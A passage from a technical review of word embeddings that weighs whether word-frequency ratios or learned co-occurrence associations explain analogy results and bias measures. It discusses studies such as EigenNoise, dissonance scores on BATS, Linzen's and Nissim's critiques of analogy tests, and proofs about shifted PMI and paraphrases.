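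*Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) later measured the mutual information between the grammatical categories of two words and found that it also falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. One standard explanation derives this pattern from the tree structure of sentences, but it assumes that dependence falls exponentially with distance along the tree, and the measurements did not show this. So a power law alone is weak evidence that grammar produces the dependence.

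The ratio also falls as the sample grows, and single documents have the highest values. Part of the reason is an error that affects all small samples. If two words with an expected count of 0.1 happen to co-occur once in a shuffled text, their PMI is log 10 = 2.3, while the many similar pairs that never co-occur have a weight of zero and can't offset it. The estimated mutual information is therefore positive even when words are independent. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) gives the usual approximation for this error, in bits:

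$$\frac{(V-1)^2}{2N\ln 2},$$

where *V* is the number of distinct symbols and *N* the number of observations. The approximation is poor when most pairs are as rare as they are in word counts, but the direction of the error is the same. Some of the dependence in the GUM samples must be an accident of small counts, which makes real text look *less* like the independent frequencies model than it is. Computing the ratio for the same documents in shuffled order would show how much. Williams and Heidenreich do not report that comparison.

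To estimate what would happen with unlimited text, they used WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles about 200 times the size of GUM, with windows of up to ten words on each side. They repeatedly doubled the number of articles, up to 16,384, and recorded the percentage by which the ratio fell each time. If it fell by 10% at every doubling, it would approach zero. If the falls halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the ratio would settle at about 81% of its starting value. The measured falls shrank roughly as a power of the corpus size, which means they shrank by a roughly constant factor at each doubling, as in the halving example. Continuing that trend gives a positive limit for every window size.

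The limit depends on the trend continuing far beyond the data. But a positive limit is unsurprising, since people do not choose words independently of one another. The size of the limit would be more useful than the fact that it is positive, but Williams and Heidenreich show it only in a graph.

Language can be far from random even when the ratio is low, because counts of word pairs miss most of its longer-range structure. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used language models to estimate how much information two adjacent stretches of text share. The amount kept growing as the stretches got longer, with no sign of levelling off over a thousandfold range of lengths. GloVe and word2vec learn only from word pairs, so the pairwise ratio is the relevant one for them.

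### Why a small dependent share can carry the meaning

The independent frequencies model cannot distinguish between equally frequent words, such as *queen* and *gravel* in the earlier example. Everything that separates them, including their meaning, is in the departures from the model. So even a small true ratio, say 0.05, would not mean that frequency supplies 95% of what an embedding learns.

Training also weights pairs differently from the ratio. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec objective with a simpler approximation that they could solve exactly. They used one vector per word for both roles and chose weights that reduce the influence of frequent pairs, much as word2vec does when it randomly skips common words. The vectors then fit

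$$\frac{\text{observed count}-\text{expected count}}{\tfrac12(\text{observed count}+\text{expected count})}.$$

For *nurse* and *hospital* this target is 19/10.5 = 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. For *nurse* and *the* it is 0, even though they co-occur 120 times. When Karkada and colleagues trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, the results closely matched those of word2vec, and the strongest directions in the vectors corresponded to recognisable topics.

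This result concerns a method that removes the expected counts. GloVe without additive terms keeps them, so it is the most favourable case for the frequency account. On real text, its exact solution gives

$$(u_{he}-u_{she})\cdot v_w=1.21+\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{he},w)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{she},w),$$

where 1.21 is the log frequency ratio in the Wikipedia corpus. Whether frequency or association matters more depends on the word *w*. For a word with no preference, the whole product comes from frequency. If *pregnant* had a PMI 3.0 higher with *she* than with *he*, its product would be −1.8, and association would outweigh frequency. The information quality ratio averages over the entire vocabulary, with most of the weight on common words, so it cannot settle the matter for the few words in an analogy or a bias test. Answering that would take the PMI values of those particular words, which the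 formula above lets anyone compare with their frequency ratio.

### Vectors made from frequency ranks

A more direct approach is to test vectors built from frequencies alone. Heidenreich and Williams build their EigenNoise vectors from Zipf's law and the word ranks in each task's own training text. They compare these with GloVe and random vectors, all with 50 numbers per word.

Besides labelling parts of speech, they trained small neural networks to pick out names of people, places and organisations, and to classify tweets by emotion. For parts of speech and names, the network received the word and up to ten words on each side. The table shows accuracy in percent with five words on each side. For tweets, the network received the average of the tweet's word vectors. "Frozen" means the vectors stayed fixed, and "tuned" means training could change them.

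| Task | Setting | GloVe | EigenNoise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Frozen | 87.2 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
| Parts of speech | Tuned | 91.1 | 89.6 | 84.7 |
| Names | Frozen | 95.4 | 86.9 | 83.2 |
| Names | Tuned | 95.6 | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Emotion | Frozen | 61.2 | 39.7 | 39.5 |
| Emotion | Tuned | 66.9 | 67.6 | 41.3 |

The frozen rows are the relevant test of the frequency account, because tuning lets the vectors learn from the labels. Frequency could plausibly help with parts of speech, since the most common English words are mostly articles, prepositions and pronouns. On that task, EigenNoise beats the random vectors with five words of context on each side, but scores lower with two (64.3% against 69.8%) and with none (74.2% against 77.1%). In the names task, most words are not names, so even a poor classifier scores well. On the emotion task, which depends much more on what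 words mean, frozen EigenNoise is no better than the random vectors.

The construction of the vectors helps to explain this. For the words ranked *i* and *j*, the table contains

$$X_{ij}=\frac{C}{i\,j},$$

where *C* is the same for every pair. The row for the tenth most common word is exactly a tenth of the row for the most common one, and every other row is likewise a multiple of the first. The table therefore has rank one, which means that one number per word reproduces it completely.

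Heidenreich and Williams reduce the table with an eigendecomposition, which splits it into perpendicular directions, each with a weight called an eigenvalue. Only one direction has a nonzero eigenvalue. Its entries are proportional to 1/rank (about 0.78 for the most common word, 0.39 for the next and 0.008 for the hundredth), so it barely distinguishes among the less common words. Because the other 49 directions all have an eigenvalue of zero, they could be any directions perpendicular to the first and to each other, and the result depends on the software and its rounding errors. Multiplying each direction by its eigenvalue would turn these 49 columns into zeros, but the published method doesn't do this. Each word therefore gets 50 numbers, 49 of which contain no information about frequency except that their columns are perpendicular to the first.

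It is somewhat unclear what they factorised. Their loss function fits the *logarithms* of the counts, but the decomposition they describe applies to the counts themselves. The logarithms would give a table of rank two, leaving 48 arbitrary dimensions. Only the logarithmic version has the frequency-ratios property, because with raw counts the dot product of a context vector and the difference between two word vectors depends on the context word's frequency.

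EigenNoise may do so much better than random vectors after tuning because its starting values are smaller, even though nearly all its dimensions are arbitrary. Each EigenNoise column has length one spread over 20,000 words, so a typical entry is about 0.007. The random vectors come from a standard normal distribution, where a typical entry is about 1. The training method, Adam, started with a learning rate of 0.001, so it can change an entry by about 0.001 per step. It could overwrite a typical EigenNoise entry within ten steps but would need about a thousand for a random one. This explanation is an inference from the published settings. Heidenreich and Williams did not test random vectors scaled down to the same size, so their tuned results don't show that frequency information caused the advantage.

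*Bit Cipher* (Zhao and Williams, 2023) instead gives each word a distinct pattern of zeros and ones in order of frequency, with the simplest patterns for the most common words, and then adjusts it slightly according to how many documents the word appears in. With 200 dimensions, these vectors scored 75.2% on tagging parts of speech and 86.2% on recognizing names, compared with 85.5% and 91.7% for GloVe. More training text generally did not improve them, because frequency ranks stabilize quickly.

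Zhao and Williams then combined each word's pattern with those of its actual neighbours. Accuracy rose to 86.1% on parts of speech and 91.0% on names, about level with GloVe, and this version did improve with more text. Adding real co-occurrence therefore closed almost all of the gap between the frequency patterns and GloVe. It is less clear how much of the patterns' accuracy comes from frequency, because they also give every word its own label, which a classifier can memorise. The comparison includes no random patterns, which would isolate this effect.

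None of these papers uses vectors made from frequencies alone to solve analogies or compute bias scores. The results of those tests on EigenNoise would also be hard to interpret, because only one of its columns reflects frequency. All the entries in that column have the same sign, so any two words have a cosine of exactly 1 when compared on that column alone. Any differences in cosine would have to involve the other 49 columns, which are arbitrary.

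## Do frequency ratios single out the analogies that embeddings solve?

Under the independent frequencies model, word vectors can lie on one line in order of frequency. If they do, matching frequency ratios cannot distinguish between equally frequent words as answers to an analogy. Counts from real text show how many candidate answers remain.

### How many words have the right frequency?

The earlier figures for *he* and *she* come from Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, who counted the words of the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion in all. In their counts, *man* occurs 443,881 times, *woman* 236,954 times and *brother* 287,544 times. If frequency ratios decided the answer to "*man* is to *woman* as *brother* is to what?", the answer would be a word that occurs

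$$287{,}544\times\frac{236{,}954}{443{,}881}\approx 153{,}500$$

times. *Sister* occurs 179,511 times, only 17% more than that. But another 1,448 words, not counting the gender words on the researchers' lists, occur between 100,000 and 316,000 times. If Zipf's law holds within this band, roughly 400 of them are closer to 153,500 than *sister* is. So is *girl*, with 141,616 occurrences.

*Son* and *daughter* fit much better. The ratio of *man* to *woman* predicts about 289,200 occurrences for the counterpart of *son*, and *daughter* has 294,043, an error of less than 2%. *Brother* is still closer, and by the same estimate so are about two dozen other words. *Male* and *female* fit badly. The ratio predicts 96,900 occurrences for the counterpart of *male*, but *female* has 282,159, so more than 4,000 words are closer.

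If we restrict the answer to the female words on the list (*she*, *her*, *hers*, *girl*, *sister*, *daughter* and *female*), frequency gives the right answers for *son* and *boy*, but it gives *girl* for both *brother* and *male*, and *her* for *he*. So frequencies carry some information about which words go together, but far too little to find one word among the 222,144 in this vocabulary.

This rules out frequency ratios as a complete explanation of the analogies that embeddings solve, but they might still contribute. Associations might lead the search to roughly the right words, and a matching frequency ratio might then make the offsets agree better, so that the program succeeds more often.

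### Gender pairs do not share one ratio

In the Wikipedia counts, pairs of male and female words have different frequency ratios. The ratios should be about the same if a common ratio produced the common direction from male to female words.

| Pair | Frequency ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| *he* / *she* | 3.36 | 1.21 |
| *his* / *her* | 2.58 | 0.95 |
| *man* / *woman* | 1.87 | 0.63 |
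| *son* / *daughter* | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| *brother* / *sister* | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| *boy* / *girl* | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| *male* / *female* | 0.64 | −0.44 |

The largest ratio is more than five times the smallest, and the logarithm changes sign for the last two pairs. *She* is rarer than *he*, but *female* is more common than *male*. If the offsets from *he* to *she* and from *male* to *female* are roughly parallel in an embedding, their shared direction must come from something other than frequency ratios.

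Grammar accounts for some of the spread in the ratios. *Her* is the counterpart of both *his* and *him*, which together occur 3.07 times as often as *her*, close to the ratio for *he* and *she*. But no such adjustment would make the ratio for *boy* and *girl* match those of the pronouns.

Given the table, frequency could still help with particular analogies. *Man* and *woman* have almost the same ratio as *son* and *daughter*, so if matching ratios matter, an analogy between those pairs should be easier to solve than one between *he* and *she* and *male* and *female*. Testing this requires a score for how well two ratios match.

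### Dissonance

Williams and Heidenreich call their score dissonance. For the pairs (*t*, *s*) and (*t′*, *s′*) it is

$$\Delta=\frac{\left|\log\dfrac{f_t}{f_s}-\log\dfrac{f_{t'}}{f_{s'}}\right|}{\log f_{\max}},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common word in the corpus. Equal ratios give a dissonance of 0. In the Wikipedia counts the most common word occurs about 130 million times, and the logarithm of that is 18.7. *Man*–*woman* and *brother*–*sister* therefore have a dissonance of 0.157/18.7 = 0.008, and *he*–*she* and *male*–*female* one of 1.65/18.7 = 0.088.

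(Williams and Heidenreich describe the score as running from 0 to 1. It can actually approach 2, if one pair goes from the most common word to a word that occurs once and the other pair goes the opposite way. Their results are nowhere near either limit.)

They applied the score to the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS as a harder and more balanced alternative to the Google questions. It has 40 categories of 50 word pairs each, with ten categories each for inflection (*student*, *students*), word formation (*able*, *unable*), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and facts about the world. Combining the pairs gives 99,200 questions.

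One of the factual categories matches British cities with their counties, such as *York* with *Yorkshire*. Embeddings do much worse on it than on countries and capitals. Williams and Heidenreich suspected that ordinary training text has too little about British cities and counties. To test this, they compared Google Books with about 200,000 Wikipedia articles that link to or from the page of any of the United Kingdom's 69 official cities. If they were right, the Wikipedia articles should support the city–county analogies better and have lower dissonance for them.

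Williams and Heidenreich correctly predicted which category would stand out. Average dissonance for cities and counties fell from 0.081 in Google Books to 0.063 in the Wikipedia sample, while it rose in all the other 39 categories. The rise was tiny for famous people and their nationalities (0.060 to 0.062) and larger for countries and capitals (0.051 to 0.067) and for male and female terms (0.072 to 0.105). This is decent evidence that average dissonance depends on what a corpus is about.

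The experiment did not involve training any vectors, so it is not evidence about embeddings. It started from a puzzle about accuracy, and the obvious next step would have been to train an embedding on the Wikipedia sample and see whether it solved more city–county questions. Even a positive result would have been ambiguous, because an article about a city usually names its county. Collecting such articles therefore changes how often the two words appear together as well as how often each appears.

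The difference in size between the corpora causes a further problem. Google Books is about a thousand times larger than the Wikipedia sample, by Williams and Heidenreich's comparison of frequencies, and the formula for dissonance divides by the logarithm of the top frequency. If the most common word occurs ten billion times in Google Books and ten million times in the Wikipedia sample, the divisors are 23.0 and 16.1, so a pair of analogies with the same ratios in both corpora would score 43% higher in the Wikipedia sample. The median category rose by about 50%, so most of the general rise could come from the divisor. Without the divisor's effect, and on the same assumption, about a dozen categories would have fallen instead of one, though cities and counties would still have fallen furthest.

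Under the same assumption, a dissonance of 0.063 would mean that the two frequency ratios typically differ by a factor of about 2.8. That dissonance is for the category that the Wikipedia sample is supposed to support.

The averages also give more weight to analogies with frequent words, so a few common names may dominate a category. Because the weights change with the corpus, a category's average could change even if no individual score did.

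Finally, it is hard to know what counts as a low score without a baseline of wrongly paired words, and there is none. Common words tend to have common partners, so correct pairs should have somewhat lower dissonance than incorrect ones regardless of the embedding. In the Wikipedia counts, *man*–*woman* and *brother*–*sister* have a dissonance of 0.008. Swapping the partners to make *man*–*sister* and *brother*–*woman* raises it to 0.038. A baseline would show how much of a category's low score reflects the relation between the words rather than a list whose words all happen to have similar frequencies.

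### Does low dissonance mean more bias, or less?

Williams and Heidenreich present dissonance as a way to find bias in a corpus with little computation, before anyone trains a model on it. They connect it to bias tests through WEAT, because one word from each of WEAT's four sets makes something that looks like an analogy, such as *he* is to *surgeon* as *she* is to *nurse*. A corpus whose frequency ratios match would support the analogy, so they read low dissonance as a sign of bias ("less dissonance (more bias)").

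The opposite reading is just as natural. If the frequency ratio of *king* to *man* equals that of *queen* to *woman*, the two royal titles have the same relative prominence in the corpus. One could call that even-handed and treat a large mismatch as the warning sign.

The formula can't show which reading is right, because it contains no co-occurrence counts. Two corpora with the same word frequencies would have identical dissonance scores, even if every nurse were a woman in one and a man in the other. Shuffling a corpus's words into random order would also leave its scores unchanged, although it would destroy every stereotype in the text.

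In the British cities experiment, "bias" means that Williams and Heidenreich deliberately slanted the sample towards one subject. Dissonance may help somewhat in detecting such a slant. But none of the 40 BATS categories tests a stereotype, so the experiment gives no reason to think that dissonance measures prejudice.

### Do embeddings solve the analogies with low dissonance?

The published figures allow a rough check that neither paper includes. Gladkova and colleagues report accuracy for every BATS category, using vectors of PMI values reduced to 1,000 numbers per word by singular value decomposition. The table lists their results for a three-word window beside the dissonance scores from Google Books.

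| Category | Example | Dissonance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparatives | *strong*, *stronger* | 0.038 | 61% |
| Nouns in *-ment* | *argue*, *argument* | 0.039 | 12% |
| Capitals and countries | *Athens*, *Greece* | 0.051 | 77% |
| People and nationalities | *Lincoln*, *American* | 0.060 | 10% |
| Members and groups | *player*, *team* | 0.072 | 0% |
| Male and female terms | *actor*, *actress* | 0.072 | 25% |
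| British cities and counties | *York*, *Yorkshire* | 0.081 | 18% |
| Binary opposites | *up*, *down* | 0.122 | 33% |
| Animals and their classes | *cat*, *feline* | 0.159 | 10% |

Comparatives and nouns in *-ment* have almost the same dissonance, but the vectors solve five times as many comparatives. Binary opposites have one of the highest dissonance scores, yet they are the easiest of the ten dictionary relations to solve.

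Across all 40 categories, dissonance and accuracy are nevertheless clearly correlated (−0.54), with lower-dissonance categories tending to have higher accuracy. Nearly all of this correlation comes from differences between the four broad types. Inflection has the lowest average dissonance (0.036) and by far the highest average accuracy (45%), whereas the dictionary relations average 0.108 and 11%. When each category is compared only with others of its type, the correlation shrinks to −0.22, and leaving out the capitals reduces it to −0.06.

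Inflected forms differ from the other types in many ways besides frequency. *Strong* and *stronger* have nearly the same meaning and occur in similar texts, so association should bring their vectors close together. The test's design may also contribute, because Gladkova and colleagues chose the 50 most frequent suitable pairs for inflection and word formation, which narrows the range of frequencies and probably lowers the dissonance.

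This check is crude, partly because Gladkova and colleagues trained their vectors on five billion words of Wikipedia and other web text, while the dissonance scores come from books. Using their accuracy for GloVe might change the correlations a little, although they found the same pattern of easy and hard categories for both methods (GloVe averaged 28.5% and the compressed PMI vectors 22.1%). Averaging over whole categories also obscures differences between individual questions. Still, if matching frequency ratios were a major reason for success, we would expect some sign of it among categories of the same type, and there is hardly any.

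### What accuracy on analogies measures

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether offsets agree. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, asked how many of the Google questions a program could solve while ignoring part of the question. For the question "*debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?", the simplest alternative ignores the first pair and returns the word nearest to *scream*. Another ignores only *debug* and returns the word nearest to the sum of *debugging* and *scream*. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it.

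With SGNS vectors and a window of five words, the standard method averaged 60% accuracy. Ignoring *debug* gave 31%, and looking only at the neighbours of *scream* gave 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction gave 45%. *Bananas* is so close to *banana* that almost any small step from *banana* leads to it.

When Linzen dropped the rule that excludes the three input words, the program returned the third input word (*scream* in the example) in 93% of cases and the second in another 5%.

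Linzen also reversed the questions, asking for example which word is to *screaming* as *debug* is to *debugging*. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, though the direction shouldn't matter if the method measured only whether the two offsets agree. For American cities and states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%, perhaps because many cities share a state.

Reversing a question inverts both of its frequency ratios, so its dissonance stays the same, yet one version can be four times as easy as the other. Linzen found that the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes for the method that uses only nearest neighbours, so how crowded the space is around a word clearly matters.

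Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, show where this comes from by splitting the correct answer's score into parts. For "*France* is to *Paris* as *China* is to *Beijing*", one part depends on how similar *China* and *Beijing* are, one on how similar the two offsets are, and one on how the first offset relates to *China*. In the Google News vectors, the similarity of *China* and *Beijing* typically contributes most. The similarity of the offsets, which is supposed to explain analogies, contributes much less.

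Frequency could affect analogy results through that closeness instead of through matching ratios. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) grouped Wikipedia words by frequency and compared random pairs. In GloVe, words of similar frequency had moderate to high cosines on average, and words of very different frequency had low ones. This might make a correct answer easier to find when it is about as common as the third input word, whatever the frequencies of the first pair. Any study of dissonance and accuracy would have to separate this effect from the effect of matching ratios.

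### Biased analogies and the excluded answer

The exclusion rule matters even more for bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) point out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* that a program barred from returning an input word can never complete "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to ..." with *doctor*. It has to return a different word, which people then take as evidence of prejudice.

Changing the code to allow input words as answers cut average accuracy across categories on the Google questions from 71% to 21% for the standard method, and from 73% to 45% for the version that multiplies cosines. It also changed the answers to famous biased analogies. The Google News vectors completed "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to" with *computer programmer* instead of *homemaker*, and "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" with *doctor* instead of *nurse*.

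This doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule, the program also returns *king* for "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to", and no one would conclude that it fails to distinguish kings from queens. The method repeats an input word when no other word is close enough. Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings contain human biases and object only to using analogies to find them.

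Word frequency can directly affect how stereotyped an embedding looks through an arbitrary cutoff on which words are searched, which has nothing to do with frequency ratios. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who published the *homemaker* analogy, searched for biased pairs among only the 50,000 most frequent words. *Gynecologist* ranks 51,839th and *computer programmer* 57,255th, so neither could appear in that search. Nissim and colleagues varied the cutoff, keeping the maximum distance between paired words at its original setting, and asked which word is to *woman* as *doctor* is to *man*. The answer was *nurse* with 10,000 words, *midwife* with 50,000 and *gynecologist* with 100,000.

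The answer also depends on the maximum distance. With 50,000 words, a slightly stricter limit gave *doctors* and a slightly looser one gave *woman*. There is no set of correct answers to use in choosing the limit.

Researchers also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues re-examined the biased analogies in three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally swapped the groups in their questions, yet they still found answers that seemed to confirm the expected prejudice. In the last version, one reported answer ranked 7,172nd on average in the list that the standard method produced. Someone choosing from a list that long could find an answer to illustrate nearly any bias.

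### A test that would isolate frequency ratios

Fournier and colleagues offer a better measure of whether offsets agree, and it is close to what is needed to answer the frequency question. They keep the words of a BATS category but shuffle the partners, so that *France* might be paired with *Beijing* and *China* with *Paris*. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that the offsets of two true pairs are more alike than those of two shuffled pairs, with 0.5 as chance.

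The shuffled pairs matter because offsets can be similar even when the pairing is wrong. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction. For factual relations, the average cosine between offsets was 0.198 with true pairs and 0.170 with shuffled ones. Pairing words from unrelated categories gave even higher values.

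With word2vec, pairing consistency was 0.85 for inflection, 0.68 for word formation, 0.56 for facts and 0.54 for dictionary relations. GloVe scored slightly higher on each. So the vectors encode which word belongs with which, strongly for inflection but only weakly for facts. Average dissonance in Google Books rises in the same order, from inflection to dictionary relations. The frequency account would predict this, but four types that differ in so many other ways provide only weak support for it.

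Shuffling partners also changes the frequency ratios, as with *man*–*sister* and *brother*–*woman* above, so some of the advantage of true pairs could come from frequency. Exchanging partners only between words of about equal frequency would break the relations but roughly preserve the ratios. If true pairs kept their full advantage over these matched pairs, frequency ratios would not explain it, but if the advantage disappeared, frequency would be a plausible explanation.

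Comparing individual questions within the same category would also help. For each of the 99,200 BATS questions, one could record the dissonance in the training corpus and whether the program answered correctly. The comparison would have to control for how rare the words are and how close the correct answer is to the third input word, since each affects accuracy on its own. No study discussed here reports such an analysis.

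Stronger evidence would come from changing the frequencies and training again. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) adds artificial words to a corpus, giving them the same typical neighbours as a real word but different frequencies, and tracks how the lengths of their vectors change. The same technique would work for analogies. Replacing nine in ten occurrences of *sister*, chosen at random, with a new token would make *sister* ten times rarer. The remaining occurrences would keep the same kinds of neighbours, but the dissonance between *man*–*woman* and *brother*–*sister* would rise from 0.008 to 0.11, about the average for dictionary relations.

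Accuracy could drop after that change simply because a rarer word has fewer examples and a noisier vector. The experiment therefore needs another corpus in which both *woman* and *sister* are ten times rarer. Their frequency ratios to *man* and *brother* then change by the same factor, so the dissonance stays at 0.008. If rarity causes the drop, accuracy should fall at least as much in this corpus as in the one where only *sister* is rarer. If mismatched ratios cause it, accuracy should fall more when only *sister* is rarer.

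The experiment should include several training methods, because the derivations predict different results for them. In GloVe without additive terms, making *sister* ten times rarer should lower its dot product with every context vector by log 10 = 2.3. In SGNS, the optimal word vectors should not change.

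## How do learned associations explain linear analogies?

With exact SGNS training, the offset between two word vectors does not depend on how often the words occur. If analogies work in those vectors, they must do so because of the words' neighbours. The rival account is based on Pennington and colleagues' condition that, for every word *w*, the ratio of *p*(*w* | *king*) to *p*(*w* | *queen*) is close to the ratio of *p*(*w* | *man*) to *p*(*w* | *woman*).

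### Conditional ratios and frequency ratios

If *king* became more frequent but kept the same kinds of neighbours, *p*(*w* | *king*), the share of its neighbours that are *w*, would stay the same. The ratio of the raw co-occurrence counts would change, because it includes the frequency ratio:

$$\frac{F_{king,w}}{F_{queen,w}}=\frac{f_{king}}{f_{queen}}\times\frac{p(w\mid \textit{king})}{p(w\mid \textit{queen})}.$$

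In a text without associations, any word *w* makes up the same share of every word's neighbours. The ratio of *w*'s conditional probabilities given any two words is therefore 1, and the ratio of its co-occurrence counts with them equals the ratio of their frequencies. Pennington and colleagues' condition then holds for any four words, because all words have the same distribution of neighbours.

Suppose that *king* occurs three times as often as *queen* in a corpus, *man* occurs twice as often as *woman*, and *beard* is five times as probable near each male word as near its female counterpart. The ratios of conditional probabilities are then both 5, but the ratios of co-occurrence counts are 15 and 10. An exact SGNS fit gives the king–queen and man–woman offsets the same dot product with the context vector of *beard*, log 5 = 1.61. GloVe without additive terms gives 2.71 and 2.30, and the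 gap of 0.41 is the same for every context word whose conditional ratios match. So even when these ratios match for all context words, GloVe without additive terms produces an exact parallelogram only if the word frequency ratios match too.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, proves the condition for SGNS. At the optimum, the dot product of a word pair's offset with the context vector of *w* is the logarithm of the pair's conditional ratio for *w*. If the ratios for *king* and *queen* match those for *man* and *woman* for every *w*, the difference between the two offsets has a dot product of 0 with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two offsets must then be equal. The argument also works in reverse, so an exact parallelogram requires matching ratios. The proof does not show why real text should have such ratios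 or what happens when the fit is not exact.

### Shifted PMI

Checking the condition takes probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The main theorem in the same work relies mostly on a single number for each pair of words, the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the invented corpus, *hospital* accounts for 20 of *nurse*'s 2,000 neighbours, and *nurse* for 20 of *hospital*'s 5,000. Their shifted PMI is therefore log(0.01 × 0.004) = −10.1.

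According to the theorem, the royal analogy holds exactly if *king* and *queen* have the same shifted PMI as *man* and *woman*, *king* and *man* have the same as *queen* and *woman*, and the four words' lists of PMI values lie in one plane. The idea is geometric, since opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. Those lengths are distances between word vectors, whereas training constrains products of word vectors with context vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect the two by assuming that each context vector is the word vector multiplied by a constant λ. For an exact fit, this gives

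$$\lambda\lVert u_x-u_y\rVert^2=\log\big[p(x\mid x)\,p(y\mid y)\big]-\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y).$$

They also assume every word is equally likely to appear among its own neighbours. The first term on the right is then constant, so the distance depends only on the shifted PMI.

Frequency still has a role under these assumptions, because rare words have longer vectors than common ones. But the theorem cannot apply to a text without associations, because a word's share of its own neighbours would then equal its share of the text, which differs from word to word.

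For random pairs of words from Wikipedia, the negative of the shifted PMI correlated at 0.502 with the squared distance between SGNS vectors, so it explains about a quarter of the variation. Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared 14 types of analogy question, including these five:

| Question type | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of shifted PMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals and countries | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
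| Plural nouns | 342.5 | 0.590 | 87.7% |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.022 | 65.1% |
| Countries and currencies | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

If an analogy held exactly for every pair of a type, the variance would be zero. Across the 14 types, accuracy correlated at −0.70 with the variance, as expected from the theorem. However, rare pairs could produce the same pattern, because a pair that co-occurs only 19 times has a noisy count and probably noisy vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not report a check for this, but one can be done with their figures. The logarithm of the median co-occurrence count correlates with accuracy at 0.75, slightly more strongly than the variance does. With that count held constant, the correlation between variance and accuracy is still −0.65, which gives the theorem some support, though from only 14 data points.

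One of several objections to the proof, from *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019), is that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, the opposite sides stay equal in length but are no longer parallel. The theorem rules out this case by requiring the words to lie in one plane.

Given the theorem's assumptions, its conditions are necessary for an exact analogy, but an example suggests that they are not sufficient. In a plane, *man* could be at (0, 0), *woman* at (1, 1), *king* at (2, 1) and *queen* at (3, 0). *Man* is then as far from *woman* as *king* is from *queen* (√2), and as far from *king* as *woman* is from *queen* (√5). Yet the offsets *woman* − *man* and *queen* − *king* are at right angles rather than equal.

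Other objections concern the theorem's assumptions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) notes that embeddings have far too few dimensions for an exact fit. It also rejects the assumption that word and context vectors are proportional, which would require every word to have a positive PMI with itself, when some words in real text have a negative one. Goldberg and Levy justified using separate word and context vectors on the grounds that *dog* rarely occurs near another *dog*, and the assumption in effect removes that separation. A revised version of the theorem's proof describes its conditions as idealised and argues that they can explain analogies without being exactly true.

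None of this affects the proof of the conditional-probability condition, which does not use lengths or proportional vectors.

### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales use paraphrasing to explain why the neighbours of the four words should match. They say *king* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* follow the same distribution as the words around *man* and *royal* when those two appear together. They note that a word and the set it paraphrases need not be equally frequent, so the explanation does not depend on frequency ratios.

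For the royal analogy, {*man*, *queen*} must paraphrase {*king*, *woman*}. They show that, for any neighbour *c*,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{queen},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{man},c)+\mathrm{PMI}(\textit{woman},c)+\log\frac{p(c\mid \textit{man},\textit{queen})}{p(c\mid \textit{king},\textit{woman})}+D(c).$$

The logarithm is the paraphrase error. The terms in *D*(*c*) measure how strongly the two words within each set depend on each other, both overall and near *c*. The equation is an identity that holds for any four words with well-defined probabilities, so it explains an analogy only if the paraphrase error is small and the terms in *D*(*c*) nearly cancel.

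In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested the paraphrase explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies, such as *king* with *woman*, appeared together within a five-word window. SGNS vectors trained on the same text with the same window still did as well on BATS as expected.

For the sets that did appear, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the correct paraphrase among 100 million pairs of common words. If small paraphrase errors explained the analogies, the correct pair should rank near the top. Its average rank was about 727,000 in the best category and 52 million in the worst. Any given three words very rarely occur together in a corpus of this size, so noise in the counts must account for part of these poor ranks.

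Another problem, which Fournier and Dunbar do not raise, would remain even with unlimited text. SGNS learns from counts of word pairs, but the paraphrase error depends on which words appear near *man* and *queen* together, so measuring it requires counts of three words occurring together. Two texts could have the same pair counts but different three-word counts. Their optimal vectors would then be identical, but their paraphrase errors would differ, and a difference in *D*(*c*) would cancel this. A small paraphrase error therefore cannot be the reason the offsets match.

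### What 200 dimensions keep

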